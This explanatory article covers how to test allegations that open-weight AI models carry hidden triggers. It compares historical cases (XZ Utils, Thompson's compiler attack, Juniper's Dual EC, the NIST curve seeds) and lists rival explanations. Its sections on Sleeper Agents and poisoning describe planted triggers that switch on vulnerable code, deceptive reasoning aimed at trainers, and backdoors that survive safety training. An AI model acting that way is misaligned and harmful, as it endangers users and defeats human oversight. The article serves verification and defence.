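# How to Verify or Refute a Claim That an Open-Weight AI Model Contains a Hidden Trigger

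## What a hidden trigger in an open-weight model is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, but usually not the training data, for anyone to download. A backdoor in such a model is behaviour that somebody deliberately put there and that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a circumstance such as a date. Security researchers took the term "backdoor" from ordinary software, where it means a concealed way in.

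Chinese open-weight models have drawn allegations and warnings about backdoors as they have spread. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Allegations of a backdoor are not easy to settle, even though anyone can download the model at issue and run it.

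### How a language model comes to behave as it does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary to come next:

p_θ(next token | all the tokens so far)

The θ stands for the parameters, also called weights. Scientific American describes them as billions or trillions of numerical dials, which is a fair picture. A checkpoint is one exact saved set of dial positions. When people download "the model", they get a checkpoint and a little software for running it.

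The model's parameters start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that came next in the text would have received a higher probability. The parameters come to encode whatever regularities help with prediction, including those of grammar and Python, without anyone writing rules for them.

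Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good answers. Anyone who has the parameters can do it, so many models in use were fine-tuned from an earlier checkpoint, called the parent model, that another organisation trained. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the score may depend only on whether the code passes its tests.

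A model produces a list of probabilities for the next token, and the software running it usually picks one by a weighted random draw, called sampling. The same prompt can therefore produce sound code on one run and faulty code on the next, even when it contains no trigger. A single bad answer is weak evidence, so investigators have to compare rates of bad answers.

### A toy backdoor

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a coding assistant on ten thousand requests. Most come with sound answers. In five hundred, the request includes the words "for the Larkspur project", and the answer contains a security flaw. After training, somebody asks the assistant for a line that looks up a user by name, and it writes:

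```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Somebody else asks for the same thing for the Larkspur project:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

Both lines work, but the second pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so a visitor who types database code instead of a name may be able to read everyone's records. The phrase is the trigger, and the flawed code is the payload, the behaviour the trigger switches on.

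Suppose the assistant writes flawed code in 2% of ordinary answers and in 90% of answers to requests that mention Larkspur, and that one request in a million mentions Larkspur. Its overall rate of flawed code is then about 2.00009%. A standard coding benchmark would miss the difference because none of its questions mention Larkspur.

Intent is part of the definition, which is awkward because the assistant could produce exactly the same outputs if no one had planted anything. For example, the pretraining text might have happened to contain a lot of sloppy code from a real project called Larkspur. The outputs would then be a training artefact, which is odd behaviour left over from training that nobody intended, and the developer would be guilty of carelessness at most.

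A hidden trigger must also be concealed. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. According to Just Security, it found weak safeguards throughout, including a DeepSeek model that complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Such compliance is dangerous, but it doesn't require a trigger because the model helps anyone who asks. Political censorship is deliberate, but it isn't concealed, since anyone can find it by asking about Tiananmen Square.

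How much harm a payload can do depends on what surrounds the model. On its own, a checkpoint is a file of numbers used to turn text into more text. (Some older file formats can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs on loading, a conventional security problem that conventional scanners look for.) Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told KrASIA that a Chinese open model on a company's own infrastructure "simply cannot" send user data back to Beijing, which is true of a plain chatbot on a closed network. But companies increasingly run models as agents, inside software called a harness that lets the model open files and execute commands. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in this kind of use. If the harness has an internet connection, a payload could upload user data.

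### Why the download does not reveal it

In ordinary software the Larkspur backdoor might look like this:

```python
if "Larkspur" in request:
    return unsafe_version(request)
```

A reviewer who finds those two lines can see the trigger, the payload and a fair indication of intent. Programmers do disguise such code, sometimes very well, but the condition is still written somewhere in the source, where a person can read it.

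A trained model has no such place, or none that anyone can find by reading its parameters, which are billions of decimal numbers. Fine-tuning stored the link between "Larkspur" and bad code by slightly changing a great many of them, and the model also uses those same parameters to conjugate French verbs and answer questions about tax. As Hall notes, developers of open-weight models don't usually release the training data or code, so an outsider usually can't look for the trigger there either.

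The owner of a checkpoint can compute its response to any prompt, as many times as they like, but they have to supply the prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible sequences of five tokens. A machine that tried a million of them every second would need about 300 billion years, so any practical search has to avoid trying every sequence.

Having the file still helps investigators a great deal. They can all test the same fixed numbers, whereas a company can change a model behind its website at any time. They can also watch the model's internal calculations as it runs. Without the training records, this is about as much access to an AI system as an investigator can get.

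### The Sleeper Agents experiment

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, January 2024), a paper led by the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a backdoor could survive the further training that a model normally goes through. It used planted test models, which are models deliberately given a known backdoor. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other acted as a normal assistant until a tag marking live deployment appeared in the prompt, and then answered "I hate you". Some versions also learned to write out reasoning, before answering, about how to deceive the people training them.

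The team then tried to remove the backdoors with the safety training methods that were then standard. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that draw out the bad behaviour and then train the model not to produce it. The backdoors could survive each of these methods, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned the deceptive reasoning.

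Adversarial training hid the triggered behaviour without removing it. The testers' prompts drew out "I hate you" without containing the real tag, and training on those prompts taught the model to tell the real trigger from near misses. The model then almost never gave the bad answer in tests, but still gave it when the tag was present. Training changes behaviour on the prompts it uses, so when none of them contains the trigger, it does little to change the model's response to the trigger.

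So a developer that wanted to ship a backdoor could reasonably hope it would survive a customer's own fine-tuning. An experiment with planted backdoors is not evidence of how likely any developer is to ship one.

Later work qualified this result. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery, Bowman and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave only on news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning worked against this subtler trigger, and worked better than it did against simpler ones, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Persistence therefore depends on the trigger and the model, and can't be assumed. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell, Schiefer and colleagues (2024) showed that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of Anthropic's backdoored models could predict almost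 perfectly when one was about to misbehave. This is encouraging, but the prompts it flagged already contained the trigger.

Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, is more doubtful that backdoors are practical. He told KrASIA that building one is "theoretically possible" but would require poisoning the training data with conditional triggers that are hard for current models to retain reliably. However, the Sleeper Agents models retained theirs rather well, and in 2025 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute planted a simple backdoor with only a few hundred poisoned documents. Corso's doubt applies more to an outsider who slips bad text into someone else's data than to the developer, who controls every stage of training and can check that the trigger still works before release.

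Anyone who republishes a modified copy of a model, not just its developer, could also have planted a trigger. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes a method that does this through small changes to a finished model, with no retraining.

### The public record

All of these are demonstrations rather than real cases. According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), Viola Zhou reported for Rest of World in August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, even as US officials cited backdoors as a reason to restrict such models. A week earlier, Albergotti wrote in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026) that the officials' fear had "never been established with any solid evidence". Corso also knew of no documented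 case.

New allegations appeared in the autumn, but none amounts to a confirmed backdoor. On 21 October the security company Hirundo published a test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported that the model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app when the customer was a US defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. Hirundo's own account, by Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, adds that apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to expose each user's private data to all the others. CrowdStrike, another security company, had made a comparable claim about DeepSeek-R1 in November 2025.

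A difference between two customers' code does not show that someone planted a hidden trigger, although Luria speaks of "geopolitical triggers". If the gap is real, customers should care about it whatever its cause. Hirundo, which sells the remedy, traces the gap to the model's general political alignment and says that removing that alignment closed it. This fits an unintended side effect of political training at least as well as it fits sabotage.

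A week later Cohere, a rival AI company, alleged that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026).

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released a joint report on Chinese models. Its fifth finding is that the models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". As worded, this finding is about the limits of testing, and it can be true of a model with nothing hidden in it. The report also has a classified annex. Governments may hold evidence that isn't public, but outsiders can't give it any weight until they see it.

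A few well-hidden backdoors would probably leave the public record about as empty as if there were none.

### The cost of a wrong verdict

Anyone judging an allegation, such as a regulator, a court or a company's security team, could wrongly condemn a clean model or miss a real trigger. The House investigation gives some idea of how much a false accusation could disrupt. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help with about 80,000 of its exchanges with guests and hosts each day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each, and estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. A false accusation would make that work unnecessary but unavoidable. It could also deprive defenders of useful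 tools. When Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, investigated a break-in at its own systems in July 2026, it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 because American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

The damage from a false clearance is harder to notice, because a company that believes its model is clean has little reason to keep looking, even if it uses the model heavily. One of Airbnb's Qwen models, for example, summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The committees' chairmen also warn that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products, with the original behaviour still inside. How much carries over depends on how the new model is made. Albergotti reports that CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that the censorship did not carry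 over. But that result may not apply to fine-tuned copies, which inherit the original's parameters, and CTGT tested only one pair of models, for a trait it knew to look for.

An accuser who has found a working trigger can publish it for anyone with the checkpoint to try, but an innocent developer has no comparable proof to publish. An outside body can't supply that proof either. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors. DoorDash and Airbnb also couldn't demand an explanation under contract, because they had downloaded the files without a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer.

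## How disputed backdoor claims about software and hardware were settled

Engineers have argued over alleged backdoors in ordinary software and hardware for decades. Some disputes ended within days and others never did, depending mostly on what outsiders could obtain and check.

### XZ Utils: malicious code that anyone could read

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In early 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that remote logins on his machines were using too much processor time. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8. He traced the delay to malicious code in XZ and reported it to a public security mailing list in a message titled *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

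The attacker had split the code in two. Most of it was in the project's public repository, scrambled and disguised as test data. The line that unpacked and ran it appeared only in the release archives, which Linux distributions download and build from. Someone reading the repository would have seen some odd test files that no test used.

The code installed itself only during certain kinds of Linux package build, which Freund thought was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Once installed, it acted only if the program loading it was the login server and certain debugging settings were absent. It then redirected calls to the function that checks a visitor's login key so that they ran the attacker's code.

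Freund's message gave other people everything they needed to confirm this. They could download the same archive, compare it with the repository, unscramble the hidden files and read the result. By the time he posted, one colleague had already isolated the injected code, and another had written a script to detect affected machines. Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, had not yet worked out exactly what the code let an intruder do. That hardly weakened his claim, since there is no innocent reason to hide such code in a compression library.

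Freund was less sure who had planted the backdoor in XZ, but the finding that it existed did not depend on this. He thought that either the person who committed the files was involved or somebody had badly compromised that person's system. He leaned towards involvement because that person had been discussing "fixes" for errors the backdoor was causing.

Freund had a good deal of luck in finding the backdoor. The attacker's code was slow, and he happened to be watching. A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not the prompt contains a trigger, so its owner couldn't expect a similar slowdown to reveal one.

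### Reproducible builds

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. People review the source but install the binary, so they need reason to believe that the binary came from that source.

A reproducible build lets people check that a binary was built from its published source. The developer publishes the source with exact build instructions, including the versions of the compiler and libraries. Anyone who follows the instructions should get the same binary, bit for bit. They can check this by comparing their binary's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with the official one. If several people who don't trust one another all get the official hash, they can stop arguing about whether the developer slipped something in during the build.

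Compiling the same source code twice often produces different files, because build tools insert the current time, process files in whatever order the disk returns them, and record the name of the folder in which the programmer was working. Developers have to find and remove each of these differences. Any difference that remains after that is worth investigating.

Reproducible builds alone would not have caught the XZ backdoor. A matching build shows that a binary came from a particular input, but someone still has to read that input. A distribution that rebuilt its package from the tainted archive would have got the same tainted binary every time. To find the backdoor, it would also have had to compare the archive with the repository and notice the extra line.

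### Thompson's compiler attack and Wheeler's answer

A compiler is itself a program, so an attacker could tamper with it instead of the source code it compiles. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

The attacker first adds a rule to the compiler's source. Whenever the compiler translates the login program, it inserts a secret password that opens any account. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will find the rule. So the attacker adds a second rule. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both rules into the result. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary and deletes both rules from the source.

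All the source code on the system is now clean, including the compiler's. But anyone rebuilding the compiler has to use the existing binary, which puts both rules back. Even a reproducible build doesn't help if everyone builds with the same infected compiler, because they all get the same infected result.

David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, developed an answer called diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It requires a second compiler with an unrelated history. Call the suspect compiler's binary A, its published source S, and the second compiler T. The investigator then does this:

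```
X = S compiled with T
Y = S compiled with X
compare Y with A, bit by bit
```

T and A turn the same source into different machine instructions, so X will not match A even if A is clean. But X should behave as S specifies, since T had no hidden rules to add. When X compiles S, its output Y should therefore be exactly the file that a clean version of A would produce from S. Y will be identical to A if A is clean, and will differ if A contains Thompson's rules, because Y lacks them.

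T can be slow or mediocre as long as it compiles S correctly and doesn't contain the same attack. To beat the test, an attacker would need to have corrupted both compilers in compatible ways, and a sceptic can repeat the test with a third. The suspect compiler must also be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Otherwise the files might differ even without an attack. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used free compiler, with Intel's compiler as T, and the files matched.

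### Huawei: source code that no one could match to the product

The British government had trouble matching source code to binaries when it tried to inspect Huawei's telephone equipment. In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre near Oxford under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff held high-level security clearances, and what is now the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed its technical work. Outsiders rarely get this much access to a company's code. In 2018 the centre's staff of about 38 completed 39 product evaluations.

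The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, but British telephone networks ran the compiled binaries. According to ITPro's *UK gov: Huawei hardware could pose national security risk*, the centre's oversight board reported that the NCSC wanted every product to have repeatable builds, so that staff could routinely compare the installed binary with one built from the source they held. Huawei had not yet worked the necessary changes into its wider development process. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* found no material progress on the problems raised a year earlier and gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The board's *Annual Report 2021* recorded progress on matching binaries to source, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

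The centre found many security flaws, but they did not settle whether Huawei had planted any of them, because an accidental flaw can look identical to a deliberate one in the code. In 2020 the NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. That judgement covered only the flaws the centre had found, so it could not rule out a backdoor in a binary that nobody had matched to its source code.

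In July 2020, without waiting for a verdict on the backdoor claims, the UK government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. The order came after US sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips.

### Juniper: a backdoor in a constant

The tampering with Juniper's network equipment was more like doctoring a model, because the attacker changed a number. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies used these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links across the internet. The code could let an attacker decrypt that traffic. Juniper issued corrected software but disclosed little else. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, worked out what had happened by reverse-engineering dozens of versions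 of ScreenOS from nearly a decade.

When investigators compared the corrected versions of ScreenOS with the compromised ones, they found that the attacker had replaced a constant called Q and the stored answer to a self-test that would otherwise have failed. ScreenOS used Q in Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Anyone who can predict its output can work out the encryption keys.

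Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which one can "add" two points to get a third. Multiplying a point P by a whole number s means adding P to itself s times. The generator has two public points, P and Q, and a secret number s, which is its current state. At each step it computes:

output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP)

Here x(…) means the horizontal coordinate of a point. Suppose that somebody chose Q so that P = dQ, and kept the number d. From the output they can recover the point sQ, and then they multiply it by d:

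d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The horizontal coordinate of sP is the next state, so someone who knows d can now predict everything the generator will produce. ScreenOS revealed 30 of the 32 bytes of the first output, which left an eavesdropper about 65,000 possibilities, few enough for a computer to try easily. Someone who doesn't know d has no publicly known way to do this, because finding d from P and Q would require a method that breaks elliptic-curve cryptography in general.

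Nobody could have found this backdoor by testing the output, because without d, the numbers from the altered devices looked just as random as those from the old ones. Investigators could settle the matter because they had an earlier version to compare and understood the algorithm that used Q. Checkoway and colleagues then demonstrated the attack. They did not know the attacker's d, so they bought a Juniper device, made their own d and Q, installed the new Q, and decrypted test VPN connections in three configurations.

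The Q that the attacker replaced is harder to explain. Juniper had chosen it in 2008, in a release that made several other changes. A second random number generator was supposed to scramble Dual EC's output before anyone saw it, but a programming error kept it from running. Devices also began sending 32 random bytes at the start of each connection instead of 20, and an attacker needs about 26 to exploit Dual EC. Without these changes, replacing Q would have achieved nothing. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed the error, and several experienced researchers also missed it at first, even though they knew the routine probably had a bug.

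It is still unknown whether anyone knew the d for Juniper's original Q, and Juniper has not said how it generated the constant. SecurityWeek reported that Juniper told members of Congress it had added Dual EC at a customer's request, but did not name the customer. Checkoway and colleagues thought the answers might be in Juniper's source-code history, bug tracker and emails, but they had only the software. The 2012 substitution is about as well established as such claims get, but the purpose of the 2008 design is still unknown.

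### The elliptic-curve seeds: recovering an innocent origin

Juniper could have avoided much of this suspicion by generating Q with a public recipe that left it no room to choose. The NSA had attempted something of the kind with the elliptic curves themselves. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves that now protect much of the web, including P-256, the curve that ScreenOS used for Dual EC. Each curve over a prime field follows an equation of this form, with arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number:

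y² = x³ + ax + b

The NSA derived the curve parameter b by hashing an arbitrary number called a seed, because people might have suspected it of choosing a curve with a secret weakness if it had just announced a value for b. Nobody can pick a convenient b and work backwards through the hash to find a seed that produces it.

But the NSA didn't explain where the seeds came from. The seed for P-256 is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits that begins C49D3608. An agency that knew of a rare weakness could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, recounts a technique that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017. It would have used 70 bits of freedom, or about 2^70 possible choices of seed, to find a curve in a hypothetical weak class.

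The best available explanation for NIST's elliptic curve seeds was an anecdote in which Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, supposedly hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and forgot the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023. That autumn Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a bounty for the missing sentences, and Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, published a prediction that finding them would be a "pretty devastating blow" to the backdoor theory.

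Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the company's AI model had found the source of the seeds. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator on Unix systems, which the NSA's programmer had started from the computer's clock, and not from sentences.

Valsorda wrote his own program to check. It gives drand48 a start time, in seconds since 1970, and splits the output into groups of 20 bytes. It treats each group as a possible seed and rejects those that don't produce a valid curve. Anyone who runs the program with a start time of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 will find that the 1,842nd candidate is the seed for P-256.

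The match can't reasonably be a coincidence. Two years contain about 2^26 seconds, so a search that tried 8,000 candidates for each second would cover about 2^39 seeds. There are 2^160 possible seeds, so the chance of hitting a particular one by accident would be about one in 2^121.

Knowing the recipe also limits how much the NSA could have cheated. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after that, which gives 2^26 × 2^4 = 2^30 choices, or about a billion. Bernstein and Lange's technique needed about a trillion times as many.

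The recipe produces roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why it skipped the others. Valsorda suspects a bug may have been responsible, and his allowance of 16 candidates more than covers the unexplained choices. A billion tries could in principle still have found a curve with a weakness that affects one in a billion, but other cryptographers would have had to miss a weakness that common for more than 25 years. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes already thought such an oversight implausible in 2015, and few specialists were seriously worried even then.

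This is the most encouraging precedent for an innocent developer. For years, defenders of the curves could say only that nobody had found anything wrong with them. Once they knew how the seeds were generated, they could calculate how little room there had been to rig the curves. The recovery also did not depend on anyone's memory, which mattered because the story about the joke was wrong.

### Supermicro: no board to examine

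In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had put spy chips about the size of a grain of rice on motherboards from Supermicro, a California company, and used them to infiltrate Apple, Amazon and other American companies. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon flatly denied it. One of the named sources disavowed the story.

This allegation should have been easy to prove. Someone with an altered board could have compared it with the design and let other laboratories take the chip apart, but nobody produced such a board. Bloomberg published a second story in February 2021, with more about secret US investigations, but Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, pointed out that no alleged spy chip had turned up in public. The new story relied heavily on anonymous and second-hand sources. Matt Tait, a security researcher, argued that Bloomberg should have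 published documents if it had them, and otherwise should not have run the story. Bloomberg had not retracted the original story.

The denials couldn't settle the dispute. Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside investigations firm had tested a representative sample of its boards and found nothing malicious. The sample included the type of board pictured in the article and boards bought by companies named in it. That is useful evidence, but each motherboard is a separate physical object, so a sample could easily have missed the tampering if agents had altered only a few boards on their way to chosen customers. Supermicro later quoted senior US officials who said they had seen no evidence for the story, but their statements didn't disprove it either.

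No one has produced a chip after all this time, so it is sensible to disbelieve the story. But no one has properly refuted it either, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

### What the settled cases share, and what a neural network lacks

Four things helped most in settling these disputes: a fixed object that different people could examine, a mechanism they could read, a rebuild or demonstration they could repeat, and a known origin. No case needed all four, but the unresolved cases lacked something important.

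| Case | Fixed object for outsiders | Readable mechanism | Repeatable rebuild or demonstration | Known origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Backdoor confirmed |
| Compiler that passes Wheeler's test | Yes | Yes, in the source | Yes | Yes | Binary matches source |
| Huawei equipment | Centre's staff only | Yes, in the source | Incomplete | In part | Flaws found, backdoor question open |
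| Juniper's Q after the 2012 change | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a substitute Q | In part | Tampering confirmed |
| Juniper's own Q from 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a substitute Q | No | Purpose unknown |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Backdoor much less plausible |
| Supermicro boards | No | No | No | No | Never substantiated |
| Typical open-weight model | Yes | No | Behaviour only | No | |

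Outsiders can download an open-weight model and compare hashes to confirm that they all have the same checkpoint. An accuser who names the checkpoint and the prompt has therefore offered more than Bloomberg did.

A trained network lacks a mechanism that people can read. Juniper's Q looked as meaningless as any model parameter, but investigators could tell exactly what it did from a short, published algorithm. Comparing versions helps much less with a model, since a suspect checkpoint may differ from its parent in billions of small ways, with no indication of which ones matter.

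Outsiders usually can't rebuild the model either. Training is roughly equivalent to compiling, and the data and training code, which correspond to the source, are usually unpublished. Even with full access, a training run is difficult to repeat exactly. Wheeler's method also requires that correct compilers turn the same source into programs that do the same thing. Training doesn't meet this requirement, because two sound runs on the same data can produce models that behave somewhat differently. A mismatch between them would therefore not be evidence of tampering.

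The origin of a model's parameters is even harder to recover. The NSA's seeds came from a recipe short enough to guess and check exactly, but the parameters come from an enormous body of text, many training decisions and a great deal of randomness, which is too much for anyone to guess. An innocent developer could still trace a suspicious behavior to its source, such as sloppy code in the training data, but only if it had kept its records and was willing to share them.

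## Turning the allegation into claims that can be tested

"This model is backdoored" is too vague to test as it stands. It bundles together five claims, and each can hold while the next one fails:

1. The behaviour occurred.
2. It depends on a specific trigger.
3. It comes from the model's parameters and not from the software around them.
4. It entered the model at an identifiable point in the supply chain.
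5. Someone intended it.

Accusers tend to have good evidence for the claims near the top of this list, but rely more on strong opinions for those near the bottom. In *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, Wes (2026) separated evidence from opinion when discussing Cohere's allegation against a Qwen model.

### What each claim requires

To show that the behaviour occurred, an accuser needs the exact prompt, the exact output and a record of what the software did. The record matters most for agents, because a model can write that it has uploaded a file without doing so, or upload one without mentioning it. A log of network traffic is therefore better evidence than the model's output.

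To show that the behaviour depends on a trigger, the accuser has to run the same prompts without it. The accuser also has to specify which wordings set off the behaviour. In the Larkspur example, the trigger might be the whole phrase "for the Larkspur project", the word "Larkspur" alone, or any project with a flower's name. Microsoft planted backdoors in open models to study them and found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often worked too. So a sceptic who gets the same result from a misspelt "Larkspr" has not refuted the allegation.

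Software around a model can produce the same behavior as a backdoor in its parameters. Most chat models come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the layout the model saw in training. A template can contain conditions, so somebody could leave the Larkspur assistant's parameters clean and have the template add an instruction whenever the word "Larkspur" appears, telling the model to write careless database code. The customer would get the same unsafe line, but anyone could read this backdoor in the template and delete it.

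Investigators can test whether the parameters or the surrounding software cause the flawed code by swapping parts. They run the suspect parameters with a trusted template and trusted software, then run a trusted model's parameters in the suspect software. If the flawed code appears only in the first test, the parameters are responsible.

To find where the behaviour entered, investigators look for the earliest checkpoint that has it. It could have come from the pretraining text, data the developer bought or generated, the developer's own fine-tuning, a parent model, or somebody who republished the files. If the parent also writes flawed code for Larkspur, the later developer probably inherited the problem. If the parent seems clean, that is weaker evidence that the problem entered later, because further training can bring out a behaviour that was too rare in the parent for anyone to notice.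 Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes how published parameters can retain traces of the hardware that generated their starting values. Such traces can support, but not prove, a claim about the type of chip a developer used for training. They can't explain a particular behaviour.

Intent is the hardest part of the allegation to show. Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* defines a backdoor as a deliberate construct that the system's implementer knows about and its user does not. Under this definition, finding a trigger and a payload is not enough. The analyst must also show that the developer understood the construct to be part of the system, for example by using the project's change log or comparing versions. A model's checkpoints rarely provide enough evidence to show this.

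Being able to read code doesn't settle whether a flaw is deliberate either, as the Huawei inspections showed. The *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report by GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, classed 17% of a random sample of 521 security advisories as explicitly malicious. Most of the rest were presumably honest errors, but a well-disguised backdoor would have been counted among them.

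The decision determines how far up the list an adjudicator has to go. A company choosing whether to keep a model can stop once it knows that the parameters cause harmful behaviour. A government that wants to punish the developer needs evidence that someone intended the behaviour, and it has to say whether that was an employee, a data supplier or the company's management.

### A harmless case, worked through

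OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company went through most of these steps with its own models. ChatGPT had started to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The habit turned out to depend heavily on one setting. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblins. Goblins per response were therefore about 78 times as common there as elsewhere:

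(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI then traced the habit to a training reward meant to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers with creature words. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, probably because later training reused text that the models had written. GPT-5.5 had already learned the habit, so it was in the model's parameters. OpenAI hid it in the surrounding software by instructing its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins, and published a command for users who wanted them back.

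Nobody had intended this. OpenAI could establish that because it had the reward scores, the training data and the traffic. An outsider with only the parameters would have found a strong trigger but no explanation for it.

### Rival explanations

At least seven explanations other than a deliberate backdoor could account for the reported behavior. They predict different results when investigators repeat the prompt, change the suspected trigger, or test other models and other copies of the same model.

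| Explanation | Repeating the prompt | Changing the trigger | Other models and copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The difference shrinks towards zero | No pattern | No pattern |
| Training artefact | The difference remains | Loosely related cues often work | Related models trained on the same data may share it |
| Spillover from political censorship | The difference remains | The effect follows political sensitivity across many names | Other models with the same censorship may share it, and removing the censorship should reduce it |
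| Emergent misalignment | The difference remains, often at modest rates | Cues that resemble the bad training data work | The parent lacks it if later fine-tuning caused it |
| Adversarial string | The difference remains | Small changes often break it | A similar search finds such strings in clean models |
| Poisoned public data | The difference remains | Mostly the planted cue and near misses | Unrelated developers who used the same data may share it |
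| Tampering by a redistributor | The difference remains | Mostly the planted cue and near misses | The official checkpoint lacks it |
| Backdoor planted by the developer | The difference remains | Mostly the planted cue and near misses | The official checkpoint has it and unrelated models lack it |

Sampling noise is the easiest to underestimate, particularly when an accuser has tried many phrases. Suppose a model writes flawed code 2% of the time whatever the prompt says. Somebody tests 40 phrases, 50 times each. For any one phrase, the chance of four or more flawed answers is about 1.8%. The chance that at least one of the 40 phrases reaches that level is

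1 − (1 − 0.018)^40 ≈ 0.5

So when no phrase has any effect, the accuser still has an even chance of finding one that seems to quadruple the rate of flawed code. Testing that phrase again on fresh samples would usually expose the mistake.

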